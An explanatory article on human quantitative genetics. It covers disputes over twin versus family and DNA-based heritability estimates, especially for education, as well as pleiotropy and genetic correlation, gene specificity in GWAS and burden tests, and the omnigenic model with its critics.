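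The argument about rare variants is strong, but the one about interactions is weaker because the averages cover mostly different traits. The Icelandic list includes many blood measurements, while the 23andMe list includes smoking, personality and common diseases, so the match could be partly a coincidence. When the geneticists applied both methods to the same 14 traits in Iceland, sibling regression averaged about 37 percent and RDR about 29 percent. None of the individual differences was significant, but interactions could still explain some of the gap. Gusev makes an exception for body mass index, whose heritability is 29 to 34 percent according to RDR and sequenced DNA, but 39 to 55 percent according to sibling regression.

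### The case of education

Heritability estimates disagree especially widely for educational attainment, and environmental explanations are also most plausible for this trait. According to Gusev, the DNA-based estimates of Wainschtein and colleagues for education and a short intelligence test were 48–61 percent before any correction. They fell to 40–43 percent after correction for genetic ancestry, to 38–40 percent after a further correction for area of birth, and to about a third when the team used 100 smaller areas. The same corrections barely changed the estimate for height.

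Nobody knows whether 100 areas are enough. Smaller ones might remove more of the confounding, or they might start to remove real genetic effects, if people with certain variants tend to live in certain places. And no correction for geography removes the effects of parents on their own children. For that, researchers need data from families:

| Method and sample | Heritability of education | 95% confidence interval |
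|---|---|---|
| Twins, 16 countries | 43% | 41 to 44% |
| Sequenced DNA, UK Biobank | 35% | 33 to 36% |
| Sibling regression, Iceland | 40% | 11 to 69% |
| RDR, Iceland | 17% | −1 to 35% |
| Sibling regression, about 80,000 pairs pooled | 8% | −11 to 26% |
| Sibling regression, Mexico City | −10% | −32 to 12% |

(Heritability can't be negative, but an estimate can be, through chance error.)

Three of the four family-based intervals exclude the twin estimate of 43 percent. A good part of the heritability that twin studies estimate for education is therefore probably not a direct effect of people's own genes. How much is unclear, since heritabilities of 10 percent and 25 percent would both fit the pooled sibling data. The true figure may also differ between places such as Mexico City and Reykjavik.

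### The replies to Gusev

The best evidence on the other side also comes from siblings. Sidorenko, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic architecture reconciles linkage and association studies of complex traits*, applied an improved form of sibling regression to about 119,000 pairs from six European-ancestry cohorts. They estimated heritability at 76 percent for height and 55 percent for body mass index, with standard errors of 5 and 7 points, and considered both estimates consistent with twin studies. For height, c² was 0.11, so the equation for siblings gives a correlation of 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.49, close to the observed 0.48. Most of the 0.11 was probably due to assortative mating rather than upbringing.

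The Australian institute QIMR Berghofer, which runs twin studies and contributed about 13,000 of the pairs, takes this as proof that the twin method works. Its *Twin studies confirm genetic insights* adds that genome sequencing confirms the same estimates. The argument is good for height, because sequenced DNA gives a heritability of 71 percent in UK Biobank and that estimate hardly depends on geography. The estimate also suggests that the Icelandic RDR figure of 55 percent is too low to apply to Britain. The argument is much weaker for body mass index, for which sequenced DNA gives 34 percent and Gusev finds twin estimates of 65 to 75 percent.

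Defenders of high heritability also argue that the estimate for intelligence is too low because the test was unreliable. UK Biobank could not give hundreds of thousands of people a full IQ test, so it used a short one with a reliability of only 0.61. Random errors in a test count as environmental variance and lower the estimated heritability. Dividing the estimate of 33 percent by 0.61 gives about 54 percent, which is within the usual range of twin studies. The correction is legitimate, but it applies only to intelligence, and the 33 percent may still include effects of parents and geography.

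Alexander discusses these replies in Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* and concludes that neither side has won. Those who favor high heritability point to how little of it remains unexplained by DNA, while those who favor low heritability point out that the total was small to start with, and both are right about the same study. Alexander finds the case for high heritability strongest for height and the case for low heritability strongest for education. But he doubts that intelligence could be more than 55 percent heritable while education is less than 10 percent, because that would seem to mean that intelligence barely affects how far people get in school.

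Biological traits such as white blood cell count puzzle Alexander most. On average, heritability estimates from relatives in UK Biobank are only about 60 percent as high as those from twins, and the gap is as clear for blood measurements as for behavior. People don't choose their partners by white blood cell count, so assortative mating is an unlikely explanation.

Neither assortative mating nor stratification can explain a high twin estimate for any trait. Assortative mating makes fraternal twins genetically more alike, which narrows the gap between the identical and fraternal twin correlations and lowers the estimate. Stratification raises both correlations equally, so it is counted in c², the shared-environment component. The other possible explanations are unequal environments, gene interactions, and differences in who the studies measured and how. For blood counts, there is little direct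 evidence for any of them.

The 2025 sibling study partly supports both camps. It describes the heritability it found as substantial and larger than GWAS have so far accounted for, but it also suggests that shared environment may have inflated earlier estimates for behavior and type 2 diabetes.

### What data would settle it

Nearly every comparison in this dispute sets one population against another. The most useful study would apply all the methods to the same traits, measured in the same way in one population, with enough twins, siblings and parents. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

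| Explanation of the high twin estimates | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| Identical twins have more similar environments | Twin estimates exceed both sibling regression and RDR, which agree |
| Gene interactions | Twin estimates and sibling regression both exceed RDR |
| Very rare variants | Twin estimates and sibling regression agree, and both exceed sequenced DNA |
| Different populations or measurements | The gap mostly disappears |

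The simplest way to improve the estimate for education would be to study more sibling pairs. About 80,000 pairs gave a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so 500,000 pairs should reduce it to about 4 points, enough to distinguish a heritability of 10 percent from one of 25 percent, or 25 percent from 43 percent. The 23andMe sample is already that large, but according to Gusev, the 2025 study left out education and cognitive ability, apparently because of restrictions on the data.

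## How does one gene come to affect many traits?

Geneticists usually estimate heritability one trait at a time, but different traits depend on many of the same genes. People have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the variants that influence height alone lie in or near thousands of them. The German scientist Ludwig Plate coined the word pleiotropy more than a century ago for one gene's influence on several traits (*Statistical methods to detect pleiotropy in human complex traits*). In a GWAS, pleiotropy appears as one SNP with a low P-value for two traits. At least four situations can produce that result, and they have different consequences for anyone who wants to change just one of the traits.

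### Four reasons for a double association

Sometimes a gene affects two traits because one causes the other. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, so a variant that makes people smoke more will be associated with lung cancer even if it does nothing in the lungs. Geneticists call this mediated (or vertical) pleiotropy. If smoking is the whole explanation, the variant should not affect lung cancer risk in people who have never smoked, and carriers who quit should lose much of the extra risk.

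In other cases the body uses one gene's product in several places, as it does with the chloride channel that CFTR encodes. Men with cystic fibrosis are often infertile because they are born without the vas deferens, the duct that carries sperm, according to *Investigation of multi-trait associations using pathway-based analysis of GWAS summary statistics*. Lung disease does not cause the infertility, so treating the lungs will not cure it.

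A gene can also affect several traits by regulating other genes. For example, the CIITA protein is a master regulator of genes in the immune region of chromosome 6, a region associated with many diseases. A variant that changed how much CIITA a cell makes would change the activity of many of these genes and could therefore affect several diseases. *Pleiotropic expression quantitative trait loci are enriched in enhancers* (2024) finds that regulatory variants associated with several traits tend to affect more genes than other regulatory variants. The omnigenic model addresses how far such effects spread through a cell's regulatory network.

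Finally, the pleiotropy may be only apparent. Suppose two neighboring variants each affect a different trait, and a SNP between them has a correlation of 0.8 with both. If each causal variant has a *z* of 10 for its own trait, the SNP will have a *z* of about 8 for both traits, past the threshold of 5.45, although it affects neither. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* points out that misdiagnosis can have a similar effect. If a tenth of the patients in a study of bipolar disorder really had schizophrenia, every schizophrenia variant would seem to have a weak effect on bipolar disorder.

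### How common is pleiotropy?

In the largest survey, Kyoko Watanabe, of Danielle Posthuma's team in Amsterdam, collected 4,155 GWAS and analyzed the 558 traits with large enough studies. CTG's *Huge genetic study on pleiotropy and genetics of complex traits* (2019), the group's own summary, reports that 66 percent of about 17,500 genes were associated with at least one trait, and 81 percent of those with more than one. So about 53 percent of all the genes tested appeared to be pleiotropic. The loci for these traits covered more than half the genome, and 90 percent of them overlapped with loci for other traits.

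Other surveys have found very different numbers. In 2011 only 4.6 percent of the variants in the main GWAS catalog were associated with more than one trait. Novo, López-Cortegano and Caballero (2021), in *Highly pleiotropic variants of human traits are enriched in genomic regions*, found that 23 percent of loci were pleiotropic, compared with 44, 49 and 60 percent in earlier studies. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of traits, because they included 41 and the earlier studies included between 543 and 1,094. A survey can only find associations with the traits it includes. But the study with 1,094 traits found 44 percent, the lowest of the three earlier figures, so the number of traits isn't the only factor.

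It also matters whether the traits are really different. UK Biobank records both standing height and sitting height, and a variant that lengthens the spine will be associated with both. Shikov, Skitchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Phenome-wide functional dissection of pleiotropic effects highlights key molecular pathways*, measured how much this inflates the count. They began with 543 traits and 469,013 SNPs associated with at least one of them, then grouped traits that tend to go together in the same people into 308 clusters. Some clusters were still correlated with one another, so they also calculated a score for each SNP from the correlations between its clusters and discarded SNPs whose clusters were too closely related:

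| How the traits are counted | Share of associated SNPs that are pleiotropic |
|---|---|
| 543 separate traits | 49% |
| 308 clusters of traits | 31% |
| Clusters, without SNPs whose clusters are related | 14% |

The last figure is probably too low. For a SNP associated with two clusters, the score requires a correlation below 0.01, but two traits can easily be more correlated than that and still share a variant that directly affects both.

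The width of a locus matters at least as much. Even the narrow windows around the SNPs on the 2022 height map cover a fifth of the genome, so a variant for an unrelated trait would often fall inside a height locus by chance. With hundreds of traits, some overlap is almost certain. In the Amsterdam atlas, the associated SNPs make up only about 14 percent of the SNPs tested, but the loci around them cover more than half the genome. Shikov and colleagues estimate that pleiotropic loci cover about 180 million letters of DNA, compared with 1.6 billion in the atlas.

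A stricter approach counts only variants that fine-mapping has identified as likely causal. *Diversity and Scale*, a study of American veterans, examined 3,201 variants with a more than 95 percent probability of being causal for at least one trait. Only 87, or under 3 percent, were linked to three or more traits. One variant in the gene APOE was linked to 24, including Alzheimer's disease, macular degeneration and HDL cholesterol. This approach avoids most false positives from variants that are merely correlated with a causal variant nearby, but it misses many real links because a variant has to pass the 95 percent threshold separately for each trait. *HOPS*, a 2019 paper named after its statistical method, finds that direct pleiotropy is widespread but comes mostly from effects too weak to reach genome-wide significance.

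We can be fairly confident that most genes that affect any measured trait affect more than one. No estimate for individual variants is as reliable.

### Genetic correlation

Counting shared loci does not tell a geneticist whether two traits tend to go together. For that they use the genetic correlation, r_g, which compares the effects of variants across the whole genome. If variant *i* shifts one trait by a_i per copy and the other by b_i, and v_i is 2p(1 − p) for that variant, then for variants that are not correlated with each other

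r_g = Σ v_i a_i b_i / √(Σ v_i a_i² × Σ v_i b_i²)

A variant that pushes both traits in the same direction adds to the top of the fraction, and one that pushes them in opposite directions subtracts from it. The result lies between −1 and 1. In the following examples, 1,000 variants affect each trait, all equally common and with effects of the same size:

| Variants that affect both traits | Same direction | Opposite directions | r_g |
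|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The traits in the last row share every variant, but their genetic correlation is zero. A correlation of 0.5 could mean that the traits share half their variants or all of them. To find out which, geneticists must estimate the overlap separately or calculate the correlation region by region, since a positive correlation in one part of the genome can cancel a negative one elsewhere.

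Researchers can estimate genetic correlation, like SNP heritability, without identifying any loci. The two-trait version of GREML tests, for example, whether one person's height better predicts an unrelated person's weight when their DNA is slightly more similar.

A high genetic correlation is also compatible with any of the four explanations above. If anxiety often led to depression, the variants that cause anxiety would be associated with depression too. Assortative mating can also contribute to the correlation if people with one disorder tend to have children with people who have another.

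### Fourteen psychiatric disorders

Psychiatrists diagnose disorders by symptoms, and many patients meet the criteria for several. The disorders also overlap genetically. A 2021 review, *The P-factor and its genomic and neural equivalents*, gives genetic correlations of about 0.20 to 0.75 between pairs of five disorders: ADHD, anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia.

*Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025) extended the comparison to 14 disorders, using data on 1,056,201 cases. It looked for factors, unmeasured quantities that would account for the correlations if each disorder depended partly on them. Five factors explained, on average, about 66 percent of a disorder's genetic variance. If a single factor explains 66 percent of the genetic variance of each of two disorders, their genetic correlation should be about 0.66 even if they share nothing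 else.

One of the factors covers schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Another, the internalizing factor, covers depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The disorders within each group shared most of their variants and had very few loci of their own. Altogether, 238 loci were associated with the five factors.

The more disorders shared a genetic signal, the less specific its biology was. The signal common to all 14 disorders was concentrated in genes for general processes, such as regulating the activity of other genes. The variants behind the schizophrenia and bipolar factor were more often in genes active in excitatory neurons, the nerve cells that stimulate others. The internalizing factor was associated with oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibers.

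This is good evidence that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are not separate at the level of common variants. It is weaker evidence that each factor corresponds to a single thing in the brain, because a factor only summarizes a pattern of correlations. Misdiagnosis, or one disorder leading to another, would contribute to the same pattern. Whether diagnoses are the right traits to study is a different question.

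### Importance and specificity

If most genes affect several traits, geneticists need some way to say how closely a gene is tied to one of them. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, propose two measures. A gene's trait importance is the square of γ, the effect on the trait of disabling a copy of the gene. Its trait specificity is its importance for that trait divided by the sum of its importance for all traits that affect survival or reproduction:

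specificity for trait 1 = γ₁² / Σ γ_t²

Suppose disabling one copy of a gene active only in growing bones reduces height by 0.5 standard deviations, and the gene's importance for all other traits adds up to 0.05. Its importance for height is 0.25, so its specificity is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. Now suppose a second gene regulates development throughout the body, and disabling one copy changes height and nine other traits by one standard deviation each. Its importance for height is 1, and its specificity is 1/10. The second gene is four times as important for height as the bone gene, but far less specific to height.

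Spence and colleagues compared the genes found by two standard methods, GWAS and burden tests, for 209 traits in UK Biobank. Burden tests pool the rare variants that disable a gene. Most of the genes that passed the burden test lay inside a GWAS locus. But when the team kept only the top GWAS loci, enough to yield as many genes as the burden test had found, those loci contained just 480 of the 1,852 burden genes (26 percent). The team also drew the loci very wide, which made overlap more likely. For height, they merged 3,374 nearly independent associations into 382 loci with a median length of 3.2 million DNA letters, enough for about 20 genes.

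Two of the height loci show how far the methods can disagree:

| Gene | Burden test for height | GWAS for height |
|---|---|---|
| NPR2 | Second most significant gene | In the 243rd most significant locus |
| HHIP | Essentially no signal | In the third most significant locus |

Both genes could plausibly affect height. Mutations in NPR2 cause short stature in people and mice. HHIP has a role in bone formation, and its protein binds three Hedgehog proteins, which help lay out the body and form the limbs in an embryo. The GWAS signal near HHIP includes many uncorrelated associations, with P-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁵, so chance cannot explain it.

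Spence and colleagues' explanation starts with natural selection. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* notes that a mutation that affects more traits is more likely to harm at least one of them. If a mutation had a 5 percent chance of harming each trait it affected, one that affected 20 traits would have a 64 percent chance of harming at least one. Variants that disable a very pleiotropic gene therefore tend to disappear from the population.

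In a burden test, the strength of the signal is proportional to γ₁² × p(1 − p), where *p* is the combined frequency of the disabling variants. Under strong selection, p(1 − p) is proportional to the rate of new disabling mutations divided by the strength of selection against them. For most traits, selection is thought to favor people near the average. In that case, the strength of selection against a gene's disabling variants is roughly Σ γ_t², the gene's total importance for all traits. The signal is therefore proportional to γ₁² / Σ γ_t², the gene's specificity.

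In the example, selection acts about 33 times as strongly on the developmental gene as on the bone gene, because its total importance is 10 rather than 0.30. Carriers of variants that disable the developmental gene are therefore about 33 times rarer. The gene's effect on height is twice as large, which multiplies its burden test signal by four, but the rarity of carriers divides the signal by about 33, leaving it only 12 percent as strong as the bone gene's.

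The same reasoning applies to a GWAS, except that the variant's specificity matters rather than the gene's. Most GWAS variants are noncoding, and a noncoding variant can be much more specific than the gene it regulates. A variant in an enhancer that works only in growing bone could change height through the developmental gene without affecting the other nine traits. Selection would act only weakly against it, so it could become common enough for a GWAS to detect. This probably happens near HHIP, though that is an inference from the general pattern.

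To test the theory, Spence and colleagues took nine traits they could confidently assign to one tissue or cell type. Burden tests gave stronger signals for genes active mainly in the trait's tissue, as the theory predicts. Noncoding variants also contributed more to heritability when they were in DNA accessible mainly in that tissue. Both results depend on using a gene's or variant's activity in different tissues as a stand-in for its specificity, which nobody can yet measure directly.

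### Long genes and lucky variants

Two factors unrelated to a trait's biology also affect the rankings, and both can make pleiotropy look more common than it is. One is gene length. A longer gene has more places where a disabling mutation can occur, so more people carry one and the burden test has more statistical power. Longer genes therefore pass the test for more traits, although their effects on those traits are not generally larger.

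In a GWAS the corresponding factor is luck, because a variant's frequency drifts over the generations as some people happen to have more children than others. Suppose two variants each shift the same two traits by 0.02 standard deviations per copy, but one has drifted to a frequency of 50 percent and the other to 5 percent. Detecting the first takes about 200,000 people, and detecting the second takes about a million. A GWAS of 360,000 people would probably report the first as pleiotropic and miss the second entirely.

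Novo and colleagues found that pleiotropic variants are on average more common and have larger effects than variants associated with only one trait. We would expect the opposite if selection removes harmful pleiotropic variants. But common variants with large effects are the easiest to detect for any trait, so studies will link them to more traits whether or not they really influence more. Spence and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent pleiotropy of the strongest GWAS hits is this kind of statistical artifact. Their argument applies to comparisons between variants and does not imply that the associations are false.

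### A gene "for" height

A "gene for height" could mean the gene whose loss changes height the most, the gene that affects height and little else, or the gene with the strongest association, and these can be three different genes. Neither GWAS nor burden tests rank genes by importance, and NYU Langone Health's *Study Clarifies How Genetic Findings Should Be Used to Understand Disease* stresses that P-values are a poor guide to importance. One better measure is the total heritability from all the variants that act through a gene. Even variants that disturb an important gene only slightly will affect the trait, so more variants contribute to the total.

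CFTR can reasonably be called "the gene for cystic fibrosis" because damage to it accounts for who has the disease, even though the same damage also causes infertility. Few of the genes near height SNPs come close to accounting for a trait in this way. Watanabe illustrates a typical pleiotropic gene with a variant that slightly raises the risk of going bald, slightly lowers the risk of being neurotic, and adds 0.02 centimeters to height. It would be odd to call this a gene for any of these traits, because its effect on each is so small.

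Pleiotropy also makes it hard to change one trait alone. Posthuma points out that altering a complex trait by gene editing would take hundreds of edits in hundreds of genes, with possible side effects on hundreds of other traits. How bad the side effects would be depends on the genetic correlations between the traits. Suppose someone could identify and edit 100 causal variants, with each edit raising one trait by 0.02 standard deviations, for a total of two. If each edit also moved a second trait up or down by 0.02, and the genetic correlation were 0.5, the second trait would rise by about one standard deviation. If the correlation were zero, the side effects would mostly cancel, and the second trait would typically end up about 0.2 standard deviations higher or lower.

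In principle, one could choose edits whose side effects canceled almost exactly, but this would require knowing each variant's effect on every trait one wanted to leave unchanged. This would be easier if pleiotropy were modular, with each locus affecting only a limited group of related traits, as some recent work reviewed in *Large-Scale Analyses of GWAS Identify Five Key Pleiotropic Genes* (2026) proposes.

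A drug that blocks a protein usually does so wherever the protein is present, so its effects resemble those of a disabling mutation more than those of a change in one enhancer. Trait-specific genes should therefore make safer drug targets. Spence and colleagues suggest that this may be why evidence from burden tests predicts success in drug trials better than evidence from GWAS does. A pleiotropic gene may have a larger effect on the disease, so it could still be the better target if a drug could act on it only in the relevant tissue.

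## How could nearly every active gene influence a trait?

By 2017 geneticists knew that thousands of genes lie near variants for a trait like height, and that most of these genes have no obvious connection with it, but they did not agree on why. Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain this. In this model, a limited number of core genes affect a trait directly. Nearly every other gene that is active in the relevant cells, meaning that the cells use it to make RNA or protein, has at least a slight effect on the trait, but only by regulating core genes. These peripheral genes are so numerous that most of the heritability comes from variants near them.

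### Weak enrichment in the expected genes

If a disease comes from faults in a few biological processes, the variants that affect it should cluster near the genes for those processes. Boyle and colleagues looked for such clustering in schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. They used a method that estimates how much each class of SNPs contributes to heritability, without singling out individual SNPs.

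They first sorted DNA by the cells in which it is active. SNPs in DNA inactive in the relevant cells (those of the nervous system for schizophrenia, immune cells for the other two) contributed little or nothing. This is a good sign that the widespread signal is real biology, because a statistical artifact would probably appear in inactive DNA too. But DNA active in most of the body's cells contributed about as much per SNP as DNA active only in the relevant ones, and the difference was significant only for rheumatoid arthritis.

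They then sorted genes by function. Genes for immune responses contributed only slightly more than average to the two immune diseases, as did genes for ion channels to schizophrenia. A category's share of the heritability depended mostly on how many genes it contained. For all three diseases, the largest category, genes whose proteins bind to other proteins, contributed the most.

Several studies of schizophrenia found that rare and newly arisen mutations were concentrated in genes for synapses. A 2014 GWAS of common variants found 108 loci associated with the disease, some of them near synaptic genes, but no category of genes was significantly overrepresented. Boyle and colleagues inferred that the genes found through rare variants play more direct roles in schizophrenia than most of the genes found through common ones.

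Enrichment could also look weak because geneticists assign variants to the wrong genes, or because catalogs of gene functions are incomplete. But Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) point out in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* that experiments that disable genes across the whole genome often show much stronger enrichment than GWAS do. Incomplete catalogs are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

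### How peripheral genes could reach core genes

Boyle and colleagues explain the spread of the signal by how genes regulate one another. Many networks have the small-world property, meaning that most connections are local but enough are long-range that only a few steps separate any two points. If each gene regulated 20 others, and those sets barely overlapped, three steps would reach about 8,000 genes. In such a network, a variant that changes the activity of almost any gene in a cell could slightly change the activity of a core gene.

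These effects can add up because peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. If the ratio were 100 to 1 and the average core gene contributed 20 times as much heritability as the average peripheral gene, core genes would still account for only 20 parts in 120, or about 17 percent, of the heritability.

The weakest part of the argument was the inference that a gene connected to a core gene also affects it. A gene three steps from a core gene may have no noticeable influence on it, because an effect can fade before it gets that far. Boyle and colleagues acknowledged that geneticists knew very little about how small changes in gene activity spread through a cell's whole network.

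If effects do travel that far, a variant that is active in a tissue should slightly affect every trait that depends on that tissue, even if the traits share no core genes. Boyle and colleagues call this network pleiotropy. Such variants would push two unrelated traits in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions, so the genetic correlation between the traits would be near zero.

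### The model in numbers

Liu and colleagues turned the idea into an equation. Person *i*'s trait is

Y_i = Ȳ + Σ γ_j (x_ij − x̄_j) + ε_i

where Ȳ is the population average, x_ij is the activity of core gene *j* in that person, x̄_j is the gene's average activity, and γ_j is how much the trait changes per unit of activity. The sum runs over the core genes only. Everything else that makes people differ goes into ε_i. Peripheral genes do not appear in the equation, but they can change the trait by changing x_ij.

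A variant near a core gene can change that gene's activity directly, which is a cis effect, while a variant elsewhere in the genome can change it through other genes, which is a trans effect. Liu and colleagues reviewed studies of yeast, flies, mice and people, and found that trans effects account for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the heritability of gene activity. They use 70 percent as a typical figure.

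Yet individual trans effects are hard to find. Liu and colleagues selected each gene's strongest trans effect in one set of blood samples and measured it again in samples from 913 other people. Nearly all of these effects were small compared with cis effects, and only a handful were statistically significant. If most of the heritability of a gene's activity comes from effects this small, there must be very many of them. Geneticists had reasoned the same way about the hidden heritability of height.

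The trait's genetic variance then has three parts:

Σ γ_j² V_j,cis + Σ γ_j² V_j,trans + Σ γ_j γ_k C_jk

V_j,cis and V_j,trans are the variances in gene *j*'s activity due to cis and trans effects. C_jk is the genetic covariance of genes *j* and *k*, which is positive if variants that raise the activity of one tend to raise the other's too. The last sum covers every pair of different core genes, counted in both orders. Covariance between genes that aren't neighbors on a chromosome has to come from trans effects, because a cis effect changes only a nearby gene.

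Suppose a trait has 100 core genes, each with a γ of 1. Each gene's activity has a genetic variance of 1, of which 0.3 is cis and 0.7 is trans. If the trans effects on different genes are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero, so the trait's genetic variance is 30 + 70 = 100 and cis effects supply 30 percent of it.

If the trans effects on any two core genes have a correlation of 0.1, each covariance is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 of these covariances, so they add 693 and raise the total to 793. The 30 from cis effects is then only 3.8 percent of the total.

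The covariances matter so much because shared effects add up, while independent ones mostly cancel. In any one person, cis variants raise the expression of some core genes and lower that of others, so their total effect has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. A correlation of 0.1 means that a tenth of each gene's trans variance, or 0.07, comes from a shared source that moves all 100 genes together. For a single gene, this shared part has a standard deviation of only 0.26, about half that of the cis effect. But it moves every gene in the same direction, so its total across the 100 genes has a standard deviation of about 26.

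More core genes mean many more pairs, so the same correlation has a larger effect. The table gives the share of the trait's genetic variance that comes from cis effects on core genes:

| Core genes | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 28% | 18% |
| 100 | 30% | 18% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Liu and colleagues think it likely that core genes are coordinated in this way, but the evidence is thin. They cite a study of gene activity in blood in which the 10 percent of gene pairs with the most correlated activity had an average genetic correlation of 0.12. Correlations as large as the example needs therefore do exist, since it needs an overall genetic correlation of 0.07 when only the trans part is shared. Over all pairs, though, positive and negative correlations were about equally common and would largely cancel. The covariances matter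 only if genes that push the trait the same way tend to rise and fall together, and genes that push it in opposite ways tend to move in opposite directions. Without that coordination, trans effects still account for about 70 percent of a trait's heritability in the model.

### Why some peripheral genes stand out

A variant's effect on the trait is the sum of its effects on all the core genes, each multiplied by that gene's γ. Suppose a peripheral variant changes the activity of each of the 100 core genes by 0.01. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical effect on the trait is 0.1. If all the changes move the trait in the same direction, the effect is 1. A cis variant that changes a single core gene by 0.3 would have an effect of 0.3. A peripheral variant can therefore have a larger effect than a variant next to a core gene if it affects many core genes in ways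 that move the trait in the same direction.

Liu and colleagues call genes with this kind of influence peripheral master regulators. One example is KLF14, where a variant associated with type 2 diabetes also affects the activity of 385 other genes in fat tissue. The main genes of the body's daily clock, which control the daily cycles of thousands of others, are another example. Nearly all of these clock genes were among the 351 loci found in a GWAS of whether people are at their best in the morning or the evening.

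The clearest examples of core genes come from LDL cholesterol. APOB encodes the main protein of the LDL particle, and LDLR encodes the receptor that removes the particles from the blood. An early GWAS did find core genes, since the 57 regions it identified contain seven of ten genes in which mutations cause inherited disorders of LDL. But those regions explain only about 20 percent of the heritability, compared with about 80 percent for all the variants that such studies capture. Another study estimated that 54 percent of million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to extreme levels of blood fats. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining heritability to small trans effects that act through the core genes. The LDL data are consistent with that account but can't confirm it yet, because most of those trans effects are still undetected.

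### What counts as a core gene?

In 2017, Boyle and colleagues offered several possible definitions of a core gene, and thought the difference between core and peripheral genes might be one of degree. Under the most formal definition, someone who knows the DNA and activity of all the core genes can't predict the trait any better by also learning about the peripheral genes.

The 2019 definition is stricter. A gene is core if its product affects the trait directly, rather than by regulating another gene. In 2017, Boyle and colleagues had named IRX3 and IRX5, which are implicated in obesity, as core genes. Liu and colleagues classify them as master regulators instead, because they act by switching other genes on and off.

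Some genes are hard to classify as core or peripheral. The protein made by PCSK9 raises cholesterol by breaking down LDL receptors. Drugs that block it work well, yet strictly speaking PCSK9 is peripheral, because it acts by regulating the product of another gene. A peripheral gene can therefore still be important and a useful target for treatment. Hormone receptors work by changing the activity of other genes, but Liu and colleagues are inclined to count them as core because they respond directly to signals from outside the cell.

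The definition also doesn't limit how many core genes a trait can have. Liu and colleagues suppose that a typical trait has hundreds, and that schizophrenia has a very large number. Educational attainment depends on many simpler traits, each presumably with its own core genes. Geneticists gain less by looking for core genes when a trait has many of them.

### The objections

A psychiatry journal published a special issue of commentaries on the first paper. Two commentators said that the word "polygenic" already covered the idea. That October, *The Omnigenic Model* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) replied that people use "polygenic" for anything from 20 genes upward, and that the omnigenic model also includes a mechanism.

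Another commentator, Xin He, suggested that variants might change a cell's general state, and thereby the risk of disease, without acting through particular core genes. Boyle and colleagues agreed that this was plausible and compatible with their own account. They had already written in their first paper that some diseases might have no core genes.

They were less persuaded that schizophrenia looks complicated only because doctors give one name to several diseases. They argued that merging a few diseases could implicate most of the genome only if each disease already involved much of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about traits that depend on several simpler ones, such as diabetes, which depends on body fat and on the cells that make insulin. Even the level of urate in the blood, a comparatively simple trait, is hugely polygenic.

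Some readers took the model as an argument against GWAS. Boyle and colleagues replied that many of the strongest associations probably implicate core genes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait*, Pritchard later heard that reviewers had cited the paper as a reason to reject applications for GWAS funding. He considered this a misreading, because the model explains why such studies are hard but doesn't make them pointless.

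The most direct challenge came in 2018 from Naomi Wray, a geneticist at the University of Queensland, and several colleagues. Quanta Magazine reports that they called the existence of core genes an unwarranted assumption and said researchers should rely on the data for each trait. Wray accepts that some diseases have one central gene. For example, a defect in a single gene causes Huntington's disease, though other genes influence when it begins and how fast it progresses. But for most common diseases, she considers the idea of a small set of core genes misleading, because illness may come from disturbances at countless loci acting together with the environment.

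High polygenicity can also arise without core genes if living things are robust, meaning that they have backups for most of their processes. One weakened part then does little harm, and people fall ill only when many parts are slightly weak at once. Suppose 1,000 variants affect a disease equally, each has a frequency of 50 percent, and the 1 percent of people with the most risk alleles fall ill. The average person would carry 1,000 of the 2,000 possible risk alleles, and a person would need only about 1,052 to be in the top 1 percent. Patients would have about 6 percent more risk alleles than other people on average, the combination would differ from patient to patient, and no gene would be central to the disease.

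The two accounts disagree about whether thousands of small genetic effects influence the trait through a limited set of genes. GWAS data alone can't settle this, since both accounts imply such effects across the genome. The 2019 version of the model incorporates part of Wray's point by allowing for a very large number of core genes in schizophrenia. Wray's objection is much weaker for LDL cholesterol, because geneticists have identified several core genes and know what they do.

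### How natural selection flattens the distribution

Another explanation for the diffuse signal is that variants with large effects seldom become common. Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues (2018), in *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits*, modeled stabilizing selection, in which people near an optimum for each trait have the most children. Let *a* be the size of a variant's effect on all such traits combined, and let *w* say how far a person can be from the optimum before fitness drops much. The strength of selection against the variant is then

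s = a²/w²

A variant with ten times the effect faces selection 100 times as strong.

Selection in the model reduces a rare allele's frequency *p* by about sp/2 per generation, while new mutations add to it at some rate *u*. The two balance when p = 2u/s. If the variant affects only one trait, it contributes about 2pa² to the trait's variance, and putting in the values for *p* and *s* gives

2pa² = 4ua²/s = 4uw²

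Once selection is strong enough to outweigh chance, a variant's average contribution to the variance no longer depends on its effect size, because variants with larger effects are rarer in exact proportion.

Selection can make a trait look much more diffuse than its biology is. Suppose 1,000 genes affect a trait, and mutations in ten of them have ten times the effect of mutations in the other 990. Those ten genes would account for about half of the heritability if variants in all the genes were equally common, but only 1 percent if selection made every gene's contribution equal.

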